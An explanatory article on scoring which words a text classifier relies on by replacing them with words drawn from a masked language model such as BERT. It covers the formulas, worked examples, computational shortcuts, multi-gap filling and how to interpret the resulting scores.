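# Replacing words with a masked language model to measure what a text classifier relies on, and the limits of the method

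## Text classifiers, masked language models and misleading cues

Replacing words with a masked language model measures how much a text classifier's output depends on a particular word. An investigator hides the word, uses a language model to generate a range of other words that would fit the gap, puts them into the text one at a time, and records the classifier's output for each version. A large change in the output suggests that the classifier relied on the word, while a small change suggests either that it did not or that the replacements were similar to the original. Researchers in natural language processing introduced the technique in 2020, and it is of interest largely because it can find words that a classifier should not be relying on. The first experiments, from 2020 to 2022, mostly used BERT, a language model from 2018, and others of its generation. Those models are small and old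 by present standards, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the reasoning behind the test applies to any text classifier.

### What a classifier returns

A text classifier is a model that takes a text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. For a film review, the labels might be "positive" and "negative", and the two probabilities add up to one. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) ran a classifier on the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", and it gave the positive label a probability of 0.979. When they replaced the second comma with "not", the probability fell to 0.457, just under 0.5.

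Researchers often state such changes in log odds. The odds of a label are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, here 0.979 / 0.021, or about 46.6. The log odds are the base-2 logarithm of the odds, here about 5.5. Each additional unit doubles the odds, zero means even odds, and a negative value means that the label is less likely than not. With "not" in the sentence, the odds are 0.457 / 0.543, or 0.84, and the log odds are about −0.25. The change is 0.52 in probability and 5.8 in log odds.

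The choice of scale can change which words look important. A fall in probability from 0.979 to 0.890 lowers the log odds by about 2.5, while an equal fall from 0.545 to 0.456 lowers them by only about 0.5. Log odds magnify changes near certainty, where a trained classifier's outputs often lie.

### Tokens and masked language models

Classifiers and language models operate on tokens, which a program called a tokenizer produces by cutting text into entries from a fixed vocabulary. Common words and punctuation marks are usually single tokens, but the tokenizer splits rarer words into subwords, so "unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able". *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke, 2021) explains that subwords let words with the same root or a similar spelling share part of their representation. Because a word can span several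 tokens, hiding one token in a replacement test does not always hide a whole word.

A masked language model is trained to predict hidden tokens from the tokens on both sides. The best-known example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained on English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in all. For each stretch of text, the training program picks 15 percent of the tokens at random. It replaces 80 percent of these with a special mask symbol and 10 percent with random tokens, and leaves the other 10 percent unchanged. The model has to predict the original tokens, and the program adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the right answers. Devlin and colleagues did not mask all the selected tokens because the mask symbol never appears in the texts on which people later use the model, and they wanted to reduce that mismatch.

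To query the trained model, one replaces a token with the mask symbol and runs the text through once. The model returns about 30,000 probabilities, one for each item in the vocabulary, which add up to one. When Kim and colleagues hid the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun", BERT assigned a probability of 0.009 to "a" and 0.002 to "not". Both numbers are small, but far above the average for a vocabulary of that size. Hiding one or more words and having a language model fill the gap is called infilling.

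The same network can also become a classifier. Devlin and colleagues added one output layer and continued training all the parameters on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. A replacement test may therefore use BERT twice, as the fine-tuned classifier being studied and as an unaltered copy that supplies the replacement words. The unaltered copy has not been trained on the labels, so its probabilities measure how likely each word is to fill the gap, regardless of how the word affects the sentence's sentiment.

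### Sentiment and inference

One of the two tasks that recur throughout the literature is sentiment classification, usually of film reviews. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) took 11,855 sentences from reviews on the Rotten Tomatoes website, split them into 215,154 phrases and had three people rate each phrase on a sliding scale. SST-2 is the version with only two labels, positive and negative. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included it in *GLUE*, a widely used benchmark of nine tasks. They list 67,000 training items for SST-2, so most of these must be phrases rather than full sentences.

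The other task is natural language inference. The classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it cannot be true, and neutral if it might or might not be. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their workers the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The premise entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the dogs may not be puppies and may not be chasing a stick.

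Their collection, SNLI, has 570,152 such pairs. The premises are photo captions, and paid workers wrote three hypotheses for each caption, one per label. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used much the same procedure for MultiNLI (MNLI). MNLI has 433,000 pairs, and its premises come from ten kinds of writing and speech, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls.

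The "correct" label in these collections is decided by human votes. For about a tenth of SNLI, Bowman and colleagues asked four more people to label each pair and kept whichever label had at least three of the five votes. All five agreed on 58 percent of these pairs, and no label received three votes on 2 percent. When a language model has just altered a sentence, people have not yet voted on the label for the new version.

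### Two misleading cues

A classifier learns from whatever goes with a label in its training data, including spurious cues, which are features that often appear with the label but do not by themselves determine it. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, found a clear example in film reviews. They fitted a simple classifier that gives every word a weight, using the review sentences from which Socher and colleagues had built their own collection. "Spielberg" and "masterpiece" both came out as strongly positive. Steven Spielberg's films tend to get good reviews, so his name is a useful predictor, but it expresses no opinion. Among the negative words, the name of the action star Steven Seagal carried more weight than "failure".

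Ordinary testing does not expose this. If the test reviews come from the same source as the training reviews, Spielberg's name appears with praise in both and helps the classifier's accuracy. The harm appears when he makes a bad film, so Wang and Culotta separately measured accuracy on the sentences where a cue points the wrong way, such as negative reviews that mention him.

Negation in inference data is a harder case. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a basic classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. Although the label describes a relation between the two sentences, the classifier was right on 67 percent of SNLI and about 53 percent of MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives about 35 percent. (The SNLI classifier that Kim and colleagues later interpreted had access to both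 sentences and reached only 63 percent, which raises doubt about how much inference it was doing.) The hypotheses gave away the label because of how people had written them. Workers who had to produce a false sentence quickly often negated something, so words such as "no", "never" and "nobody" became strong signs of contradiction. Entailments with negation are rare. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes a MultiNLI training set of 206,175 pairs in which only 1,521 are entailments containing one of four such words, a list that does not include "not".

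*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes between words like "Spielberg" and words like "not", which many researchers had grouped together as spurious features. Replacing the director's name in a sentence that calls his new film brilliant leaves the review as positive as before. In other cases, the word affects the correct label. For example, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise stating that the differential compounds to a hefty sum over time. The contradiction remains if "never" replaces "not" but disappears if "probably" does, so anybody labelling the pair has to take account of the word.

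Yet the word "not" does not determine the label by itself. Williams and colleagues give a MultiNLI pair whose premise mentions 8 million in relief for emergency housing and whose hypothesis adds that the money was "still not enough to solve the problem". The pair is labelled neutral, so a classifier that returned "contradiction" at every "not" would get it wrong. Even so, a good inference classifier should often change its output a lot when "not" is removed, whereas a large change when another name replaces Spielberg's is a symptom of a fault in a sentiment classifier.

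### From erasing words to replacing them

The replacement test descends from an older idea, that you can measure what a feature contributes to a prediction by removing it and predicting again. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko described this approach for classifiers in general in 2008. According to *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017), they proposed three ways to remove a feature. The first is to mark it as unknown, which few classifiers allow. The second is to retrain the classifier without it, which is infeasible for a large network with thousands of features. The third is to try the values the feature might have had and average the predictions, giving more weight to likelier values. They based the weights on how common each value is overall, regardless of the rest of the input.

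In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied the idea to words. They erased a word without replacing it and scored it by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. On the Stanford film reviews, "masterpiece" had the highest score for their most accurate network. Some words had negative scores, which means that the network did better without them. One was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a compliment that the network had trouble recognising. Li and colleagues used such cases to diagnose errors.

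Erasing a word may leave a text unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Researchers working on images addressed this problem first. Zintgraf and colleagues replaced small patches of a photograph with pixel values sampled to agree with the surrounding pixels, and compared this with using patches from other photographs. Sampling from the surrounding pixels produced importance maps that matched the object more closely, at least in the pictures they chose to show.

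Doing the same for text requires a model of which words fit a given context, such as BERT, which two groups used in 2020. In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) gave the example "It's a masterpiece". Deleting the last word might lower a classifier's score just because the remainder is ungrammatical, whereas replacing it with "classic" or "failure" leaves a grammatical sentence. They also masked "forced" in a review that reads "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" and drew 100 replacements from BERT, which included "familiar" nine times, "warm" four times and "cold" three times. Their classifier, which had 94.5 percent accuracy on SST-2, still gave a probability of about 1 for negative when the replacement was "cold". With "warm", the probability fell to 0.0007, even though the review still contained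 "thoroughly condescending".

Kim and colleagues averaged the classifier's output over the possible replacements, weighting each by its probability under BERT, and reported the result in log odds. They knew of no earlier attempt to do this in language processing. Both groups wanted to know how a classifier's output would change, on average, if another plausible word replaced the original.

Using a masked language model's replacements to find misleading cues depends on two assumptions. The first is that the infilled text is natural enough for the classifier to behave as it does on real text. The second is that the investigator knows the correct label of the new text, or has good reason to think it hasn't changed.

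## How the replacement score is computed

To score one word of a text for one label, an analyst needs the classifier and a masked language model. The computation has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the original text and record the label's probability.
2. Replace the word with the mask symbol and run the masked model once to get a probability for each candidate word.
3. Put each candidate into the gap in turn and run the classifier on the new text.
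4. Multiply each of these outputs by the masked model's probability for the candidate, and add up the products. The sum is the classifier's average output over the infilled texts.
5. Subtract the average from the original output.

Scoring a whole sentence means repeating steps 2 to 5 for every word. The weights in step 4 keep unlikely replacements from dominating the average. In the "great fun" review, for example, the replacement "not" changes the classifier's output sharply, but its weight is 0.002, so it lowers the average by about 0.001.

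### Two published formulas

Harbecke and Alt subtract probabilities. Write f(x) for the classifier's probability for the label on the original text, and p(w) for the masked model's probability that word w fills the gap. Their score is

score = f(x) − Σ p(w) · f(x with w in the gap)

where the sum runs over all candidates. In practice they estimated the sum by averaging the classifier's outputs over their 100 draws from BERT, so a word that came up nine times counted nine times.

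The score lies between −1 and 1. A positive score means that the classifier gave the label a higher probability with the original word than, on average, with the replacements. The sign can be surprising, as when Harbecke scored the words of "good film, but very glum", which the classifier labelled positive with a probability of 0.98. "Glum" got a positive score because 26 of the 100 replacements were "bad", which lowered the probability to 0.003.

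For any one word, the scores for all the labels add up to zero, since whatever probability one label gains the others must lose. In some other explanation methods, the scores of all the words in a sentence add up to the classifier's output, but here they do not. Harbecke and Alt prove that no method can have both properties, because the first would make the total over all words and labels zero and the second would make it one.

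Kim and colleagues use the same average but convert both terms to log odds before subtracting:

score = log odds of f(x) − log odds of [Σ p(w) · f(x with w in the gap)]

The method averages the classifier's probabilities and then converts the average to log odds. Reversing the order gives a different result. Suppose two equally likely replacements produce probabilities of 0.999 and 0.5. Their average is about 0.75, which has log odds of 1.6. Averaging the two log odds, 10.0 and 0, would give 5.0.

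### A worked example

For example, the classifier gave the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" a probability close to 1 of being negative. Harbecke and Alt list 16 replacements for "forced", which together made up 43 of the 100 draws.

| Replacement for "forced" (times drawn) | Draws | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| familiar (9), cold (3), low, old, quiet, yes, young (2 each) | 22 | 0.99 to 1 |
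| bold (2) | 2 | 0.63 |
| ancient (3) | 3 | 0.074 |
| warm (4), beautiful, nice, perfect, real, sweet, wonderful (2 each) | 16 | below 0.01 |

Multiplying each probability by its number of draws and adding the results gives 23.5. Dividing by 43 gives an average of about 0.55, so the score for "forced" on these draws is about 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

The other 57 draws are not listed, and depending on their probabilities, the score could be anywhere from 0.20 (if all were 1) to 0.77 (if all were 0). Even with all 100 draws, the score is an estimate from a sample, and outputs this spread out give it a standard error of about 0.05.

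In log odds, the score depends heavily on how close the original probability was to 1. The average of 0.55 has log odds of about 0.3. The log-odds score is 6.4 if the original probability was 0.99 and 13.0 if it was 0.9999, although the difference in probabilities is about 0.45 in both cases.

### The spread of the outputs

Harbecke and Alt propose a second measure, the standard deviation of the classifier's output over the replacements:

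spread = √( Σ p(w) · [f(x with w in the gap) − average]² )

For the 43 listed draws, it is about 0.48. Its maximum is 0.5, when half the outputs are 0 and half are 1.

The formula does not include the original word, so the spread is the same whatever word stood in that position. Suppose the review had read "warm, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Hiding the first word would leave the same text as before, so the distribution of replacements, the average of 0.55 and the spread of 0.48 would not change. Only the first term of the score would change, from about 1 to 0.0007, giving "warm" a score of −0.55 for the negative label.

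The spread helps to interpret a score near zero. If the spread is also near zero, the classifier's output hardly depends on which plausible word fills the gap. If the spread is large, other words would have changed the output, and the original word happens to produce an output close to the average.

### Cost and shortcuts

Running the classifier takes almost all the compute. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 items, so a full calculation for a 20-token sentence takes 20 runs of the masked model and about 610,000 runs of the classifier. Drawing replacement words at random is one way to reduce the number of classifier runs, and repeated draws of the same word need only one run.

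Kim and colleagues instead drop every candidate whose probability is below a threshold. They compared the resulting scores with those from the full sum, and also tried keeping a fixed number of the most likely candidates.

| Candidates kept | Average number per position | Correlation with the full sum |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above 0.000001 | 3,186 | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 0.00001 | 791 | 0.9999 |
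| Probability above 0.0001 | 171 | 0.9988 |
| Probability above 0.001 | 33 | 0.9928 |
| Likeliest 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9958 |
| Likeliest 100 | 100 | 0.9823 |

The chosen probability threshold was 0.00001, which keeps about 2.6 percent of the vocabulary. A threshold works better than a fixed number of candidates because the number of plausible words varies by position. For example, few words can follow "thoroughly" in a hostile review, but hundreds could begin the review. A threshold of 0.001 kept an average of 33 candidates, which reproduced the full scores better than the 100 most likely words did.

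After dropping candidates, the analyst should divide the sum by the total probability of those that remain, so that the weights add up to one. Kim and colleagues include this division in their formula but leave it out of their printed algorithm, and the omission can matter when the score is computed in log odds. Suppose the classifier returns 0.999 whichever word fills the gap, and the remaining candidates hold 98 percent of the probability. Without the division, the average is 0.979, and a word that makes no difference gets a score of 4.4 instead of 0.

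Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, went further and kept only the ten most likely candidates. On average, these accounted for 81 percent of BERT's probability in SST-2 reviews and around 90 percent in two collections of longer texts. The resulting scores on SST-2 had an average correlation of only 0.72 with the thresholded scores, although the researchers reached the same conclusions about the method as a whole with both versions. Scores for individual words can differ a lot between the two. In a review of an "intriguing documentary which is emotionally diluted", the log-odds score of "emotionally" was 0.4 with the threshold and 4.1 with the top ten, even though the two sets of scores for that sentence had a correlation of 0.95. Ten candidates may be enough to compare methods over thousands of sentences, but they are a weak basis for a claim about one word.

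### Filling several gaps

Sometimes one token is too small a unit to replace. An analyst may want the joint effect of two words, such as "not good", or the word of interest may span several subwords. If the analyst hides only the "watch" in "unwatchable", the replacements have to fit between "un" and "able", which allows "bear" but rules out "delightful".

Harbecke hid the whole word, however many tokens it had, and replaced it with a single token. This works best with a masked model that mostly predicts whole words, which is one reason he chose BERT. Using a single token still rules out any replacement that needs more than one, and the surrounding words can narrow the choice further. If "relies" is hidden in "relies on", only verbs that go with "on" will fit.

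For two hidden tokens, Kim and colleagues multiply two probabilities. The masked model first sees the text with both gaps and gives a distribution for one of them. The analyst fills that gap with a candidate and runs the model again to get a distribution for the other. The probability of the pair is

p(a, b) = p(a with both gaps open) · p(b with a filled in)

The same procedure extends to longer spans, but the amount of computation grows quickly. Two gaps allow 30,522², or about 932 million, pairs, and the classifier has to run on each one. Even with 791 candidates per gap, there are still about 626,000 pairs. The masked model also has to run again for each candidate in the first gap.

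Both gaps can be filled from a single run of the model, but the two words may then not fit together. A masked model that gives both "San" and "New" a good chance in the first gap, and both "Francisco" and "York" in the second, will sometimes produce "San York". Newer systems called masked diffusion language models, which write text by filling in masks over several rounds, involve the same choice. *PIG* (2026) explains that filling masks one after another takes one run per mask, while filling them in parallel takes one run in all. But the parallel method treats the words as independent of each other given the rest of the text, and *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) points out that this assumption does not hold in general.

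*Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) gives a numerical example. Of 100 short sequences, 34 begin with AB, 21 with AB′, 35 with A′B and 10 with A′B′. A model trained on them gives A a probability of 0.55 in the first gap and B a probability of 0.69 in the second. Choosing the more likely token in each gap produces AB, although A′B is the most common pair. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives the rarest pair, A′B′, a probability of 0.14, compared with its true frequency of 0.10. In a replacement test, errors like this would put weight on pairs of words that rarely occur together.

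### When the order of filling matters

Filling the gaps one at a time avoids the independence assumption. However, the probability a masked model gives to a pair of words then usually depends on which gap it fills first, although by the rules of probability the order should make no difference.

*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) uses a counting argument to explain why a masked model's predictions may not fit any single probability distribution over texts. With a vocabulary of two words and texts two words long, there are four possible texts. Their probabilities must add up to one, so three numbers determine the whole distribution. A masked model gives four numbers: the probability of a given first word for each possible second word, and vice versa. Training does not force these four numbers to agree with any single distribution. The surplus is far larger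 for real vocabularies and sentences. A model that predicts only from left to right gives exactly the number of probabilities required, so its predictions always define one distribution.

Young and colleagues measured the disagreement with 7,431 sets of four word pairs, such as "Brown cats", "Brown dogs", "White cats" and "White dogs" at the start of a sentence about American pets. Eight conditional probabilities connect the words in each set, and any seven of them determine the eighth. The researchers calculated the eighth from the other seven and compared it with the value from RoBERTa, a better-trained relative of BERT. The two values typically differed by a factor of a little over two, and a calculated "probability" could exceed 1. They caution that sets built in another way might give somewhat different figures. The problem also appears in larger models that can fill one mask with several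 tokens. UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, gave different answers to 14 percent of the multiple-choice questions in a general-knowledge benchmark when the masking pattern changed.

*CONTESTS* (Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend, 2024) compared the two orders for adjacent words in Wikipedia articles and in news published after the models' training. All seven masked models tested were inconsistent on both collections. The median discrepancy was close to zero, but discrepancies varied widely between word pairs, though less in larger models. The choice of order may therefore have little effect on an average over many texts, but it could change the score for a single phrase. The true words tended to get a higher probability when the model first filled the gap it was more certain about, so filling that gap first is a reasonable rule for analysts.

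One remedy is to search for the joint distribution closest to all the model's single-gap predictions. Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, did this for pairs of tokens and measured the results by perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a prediction is spread over, so lower is better. For adjacent tokens in SNLI sentences, treating the two as independent gave BERT a perplexity of 75, while the fitted distribution reached 22. For tokens picked at random from the sentence, the figures were 19 and 13. Assuming independence therefore raises perplexity most for adjacent tokens, which include the pieces of a split word. But the fitting took more than 28,000 runs of BERT for each example and is not practical for whole sentences.

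Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, proves that a perfectly trained masked diffusion model would give the same joint distribution whatever order it filled the gaps in. Filling dependent words in parallel would still be wrong, even with such a model. *DUEL* (2026) observes that an imperfectly trained model defines a family of distributions, one for each rule for choosing the order. An analyst who fills several gaps therefore needs to fix the order too in order to fully specify the replacements.

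These studies measured word probabilities, and it is less clear how much the inconsistencies affect a classifier's scores. The limited evidence suggests that the effect may be small. Pham and colleagues combined BERT with LIME, a method that hides many random subsets of a text's words to find out which ones matter. They got similar results whether BERT filled the gaps all at once or one at a time. However, they always used the most likely word for each gap, so their comparison does not cover averages over many replacements.

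### Choices an analyst must report

Two people can get different replacement scores for the same word and classifier. To make a score reproducible, an analyst has to report at least four choices.

The first is the masked model, including any further training. Kim and colleagues tried giving every vocabulary item equal weight, weighting items by their frequency in the training data, and using BERT before and after fine-tuning it to predict hidden words in SST-2. In their example, fine-tuning lowered the score of "film" from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. Judging by eye from example sentences, they considered the new scores more reasonable, since neither word is a strong sign of whether a review is favourable. The example shows how far scores can move when only the masked model changes, and that change need not be large. When Pham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2,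 its average loss on hidden words fell only from 3.50 to 3.29.

The cut-off is also a choice, so the report should state the threshold, the number of candidates or the number of random draws, and whether the remaining weights were rescaled to add up to one. If several tokens were hidden, it should also state the order in which they were filled.

Analysts should also say whether the original word can be its own replacement. Both published methods allow this. For "good film, but very glum", 34 of the 100 replacements for "good" were "good" again, and these repeats move the score towards zero.

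Finally, a score has to be reported with its scale, because the same word in the same review can score 0.45 as a difference in probability and 6.4 as a difference in log odds.

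## What the score means: effect on the model, effect on the label, correlation in the data

A replacement score measures how one classifier's output changes when one word is replaced. People often call a word "important" if replacing it changes the output, but "important" can also mean that replacing the word changes the correct label, or that the word and the label often occur together in the data. The replacement score does not measure either of these.

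### One cue, three answers

For negation words such as "never", the three quantities differ. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a sample of MultiNLI with equal numbers of each label. Among pairs whose hypothesis contained a negation word, 53 percent were contradictions, compared with a third of the whole sample. A language model then rewrote such pairs to remove the negation without changing how the two sentences relate, and a second language model checked the result. The classifier's probability of contradiction fell by an average of 7.9 percentage points. The rewrites were meant to preserve the correct label, and 94 of 100 did so in an audit covering all the cues studied.

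So the cue was strongly correlated with the label and had a moderate effect on the classifier, while these edits almost never changed the correct label. Other edits, such as replacing "not" with "probably", would have changed it more often. The 7.9 points are an upper limit, because the rewrites often removed several overlapping cues at once.

Correlation in the training data is not enough to determine what a classifier relies on. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same pairs and tested whether each relied on ten cues. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Only BERT used the cue of "no" or "none" in the hypothesis together with "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, which multiplies the odds of contradiction by 5.4. The test did not show that either classifier relied on the cue with the strongest correlation, which multiplies the odds by ten. However, removing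 that cue still lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points, and the test may have had too few examples to detect an effect, since the cue occurs in only 1 percent of contradictions.

A word's correlation with the label also doesn't show whether changing the word would change the correct label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines reviewers who like pizza. In their reviews, the word "pizza" goes with positive labels, but changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the label the same. A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. In a collection of four equally common reviews, "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" are positive, while "wasn't delicious" and "was disappointing" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, so no word correlates with the label, yet swapping any one of them for its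 opposite reverses the label. Eisenstein expects such perfect balance to be extremely rare in real data.

A classifier can even be more accurate for relying on a feature that neither affects the label nor correlates with it. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Leaving out random variation, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. A reading of 129 suggests diabetes after 10 grams but is normal after 110. The breakfast doesn't cause or prevent diabetes, and diabetics eat no more or less of it than other people, but a good classifier would still use it to interpret the reading.

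Whether a large replacement score is good or bad therefore depends on whether the replacement should change the correct label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not matter, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse the label. A model whose output changes a lot fails an invariance test but passes a sensitivity test.

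### The causal argument

The case for reading the score as a causal effect has three premises:

1. A trained classifier is a fixed function of its input, so the same text always produces the same output.
2. The analyst chooses the new word. Whatever led the original writer to choose the old one cannot explain a change in the output.
3. All the other words stay the same.

Any difference between the two outputs is therefore an effect of the swap. This argument is strong, and it doesn't depend on a theory of why people write what they do. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make the same point in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* by distinguishing the features of a real object from the values an algorithm receives as input. Those inputs cause the output, whatever the causal relations among the real features.

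The conclusion is equally narrow because it concerns only the classifier. We can't infer from it what would have happened if the reviewer had liked the film less, since that reviewer would probably have changed more than one word.

The replacement score averages over many swaps, so it also requires choosing a distribution to draw the replacements from. Setting an input by drawing it at random from a chosen distribution is called a stochastic intervention. The effect is still causal, but its size depends on the distribution. In "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", the score for "forced" would be about 0 if the only replacement were "cold" and almost 1 if it were "warm". The listed draws from BERT gave 0.45, and all three scores are correct for the same classifier.

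If the classifier ignores a word, every replacement produces the original output, so the score is exactly zero whatever distribution the replacements are drawn from. A nonzero score therefore proves that the output depends on the word in that text. The output may also depend on a word that scores zero, because increases and decreases may cancel out or the replacements may all resemble the original.

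### Is the score a treatment effect?

Pham and colleagues describe the score in the language of medical trials. Keeping the word is one treatment, written T = 1, and "realistically" removing it is the other, T = 0. The individual treatment effect is

effect = f(x) − E[ f(x) | do(T = 0) ]

where E is an average and "do" marks something that the analyst sets rather than observes. In their view, the deletion score is a biased estimate of this effect because it relies on a single unrealistic text, while input marginalization gives the closest estimate available in language processing.

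Doctors have to estimate treatment effects because they cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug. An analyst can run the same classifier on both the original and the changed text, but still has to define what "removing" a word means. Replacing "forced" with "cold" or with "warm" removes it either way, with opposite results, and nothing in the text or the classifier determines how much weight each replacement should get. The effect has no true value until the analyst fixes the weights, after which the full sum over replacements gives it exactly.

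Two details of the published method also fit the notation badly. First, the average for T = 0 includes the original word, which is like giving the drug to some patients in the control group. Joshi and colleagues exclude the original word when they define a replacement's effect on the correct label. Second, the formula subtracts probabilities, as Harbecke and Alt's score does, whereas Kim and colleagues subtract log odds.

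Calling the score "the effect of replacing the word with a draw from a particular masked model" is more accurate than calling it an "individual treatment effect", because it includes the comparison the score depends on.

### Should the replacement fit the other words?

Researchers disagree about which distribution to use for replacement words. They can use BERT to predict words from the rest of the text, or draw words independently of the text, for example by how common they are in film reviews. The disagreement began with Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds features one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. Computing them requires a rule for filling in the features not yet added.

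Janzing and colleagues argue that missing features should be drawn independently of the known ones. If an analyst has set the known features by hand, they carry no information about the missing ones, which should therefore keep their usual distribution. They give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that are always equal in the data. The function returns the first input and ignores the second. If the draws depend on the known input, the second input gets a Shapley value of 0.25 or −0.25, because knowing it reveals the first. With independent draws, it gets zero.

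This objection does not apply directly to replacement scores, which hide one word and keep all the others. The ignored input then scores zero whether or not its replacement is drawn to fit the other input. The problem is with the first input, on which the function depends entirely. A draw that depends on the second input always restores the original value, so the score is zero, while independent draws give 0.5 or −0.5. Fitting replacements to the context can therefore make the test miss a word the classifier relies on, rather than credit one it ignores, especially when the other words make the hidden word easy to predict.

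The best argument for drawing replacement words independently of the context is that the rest of the review then doesn't affect the baseline. Suppose a classifier returns 0.99 for negative when a gap is filled with a hostile adjective and 0.20 when it is filled with a friendly one. In a scathing review, a masked model might propose hostile adjectives 90 percent of the time. The average is then 0.91, and the original hostile adjective scores only 0.08. If hostile and friendly adjectives were equally likely, the average would be 0.595 and the score about 0.40. The classifier responds to the word identically in both cases, but the first score measures how much the word adds to what the context already suggests.

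The strongest argument against drawing replacement words independently of their context is that this mostly produces nonsense. The most common tokens in English are punctuation and words such as "the" and "of", so "It's a masterpiece" would often become "It's a the". A classifier's output on that string may have little to do with how it treats "masterpiece" in a review. Harbecke and Alt argue that a classifier that has learned some syntax should be tested only on inputs that could plausibly occur. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes the same problem in other kinds of data, where independent draws isolate the model's response but often create combinations of values that could never occur. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), widely used Shapley software still draws values independently by default.

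Kim and colleagues preferred BERT's probabilities to equal or frequency-based weights in their tests on film reviews. However, they judged the results by whether the highlighted words ought to affect sentiment, so an accurate method would have looked inaccurate if the classifier relied on "film".

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) say in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model responds to. The researchers trained a model on loan records, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their averages one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with rankings based on independent draws. This result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model like theirs, a feature's Shapley value from independent draws is exactly the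 change from setting that feature to its average.

A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response wants to learn about the genes rather than the model. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. They found more of the 40 with draws that respected the correlations, because those draws gave credit to related genes that the model had left out.

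For text, it is safer to let the replacements depend on the context, provided that the analyst does not treat a low score as proof that the classifier ignores the word. Independent draws seem better suited to measuring what a classifier relies on, since that is a question about the model. However, both of these experiments used linear models, in which changing a feature has the same effect whatever the other features are, even in impossible combinations, and this is not guaranteed in a neural network.

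As a compromise, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) trained their infilling model only on posts labelled neutral when they studied hate speech classifiers in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. A language model trained on all kinds of posts may fill a gap next to the name of a minority group with more abuse, and then the classifier is right to go on predicting hate. They wanted replacements that would fit the surrounding words without bringing back the abuse. The score then compares the original word with what a neutral post might have contained.

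In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey 105 works and conclude that no method of this kind is free of assumptions. They ask researchers to report the reference they used. For a replacement test, that means naming the distribution and explaining why it suits the question.

### Redundant and interacting words

Even when replacements come from a sensible distribution, changing one word at a time can mislead. Suppose a review calls a film "superb, excellent" and the classifier returns 0.95 for positive if either word is present, but 0.50 if neither is. Replacing only one of them with a neutral word changes nothing, because the other is still there. Both words therefore score zero, although together they raise the output from 0.50 to 0.95.

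Suppose the classifier returns 0.95 only if two words are both present, as it might for "top" and "notch" in "top notch". Replacing either word lowers the output to 0.50, so each is credited with the full effect.

| Measure | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score of each word | 0 | 0.45 |
| Score when both are hidden together | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.225 | 0.225 |

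Shapley values avoid the zeros and the double counting, but they are the same in both columns, so they can't distinguish the two cases. *Null importance* (2026) explains that a feature's contribution when all the others are available is a different quantity from its average contribution over all subsets, and that a zero means something different for each. Comparing the joint score with the sum of the single scores is more informative. If the joint score is much larger, the words are probably redundant, and if it is smaller, they probably depend on each other.

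It is hard to know which words to hide together. A 20-word review has 190 pairs, and redundant praise may involve more than two words. Balkır and colleagues change random groups of words and divide the resulting change in the prediction equally among the words in each group. This can reveal redundancy with a reasonable amount of computation, but each word's score also includes some of the change caused by other words in its group.

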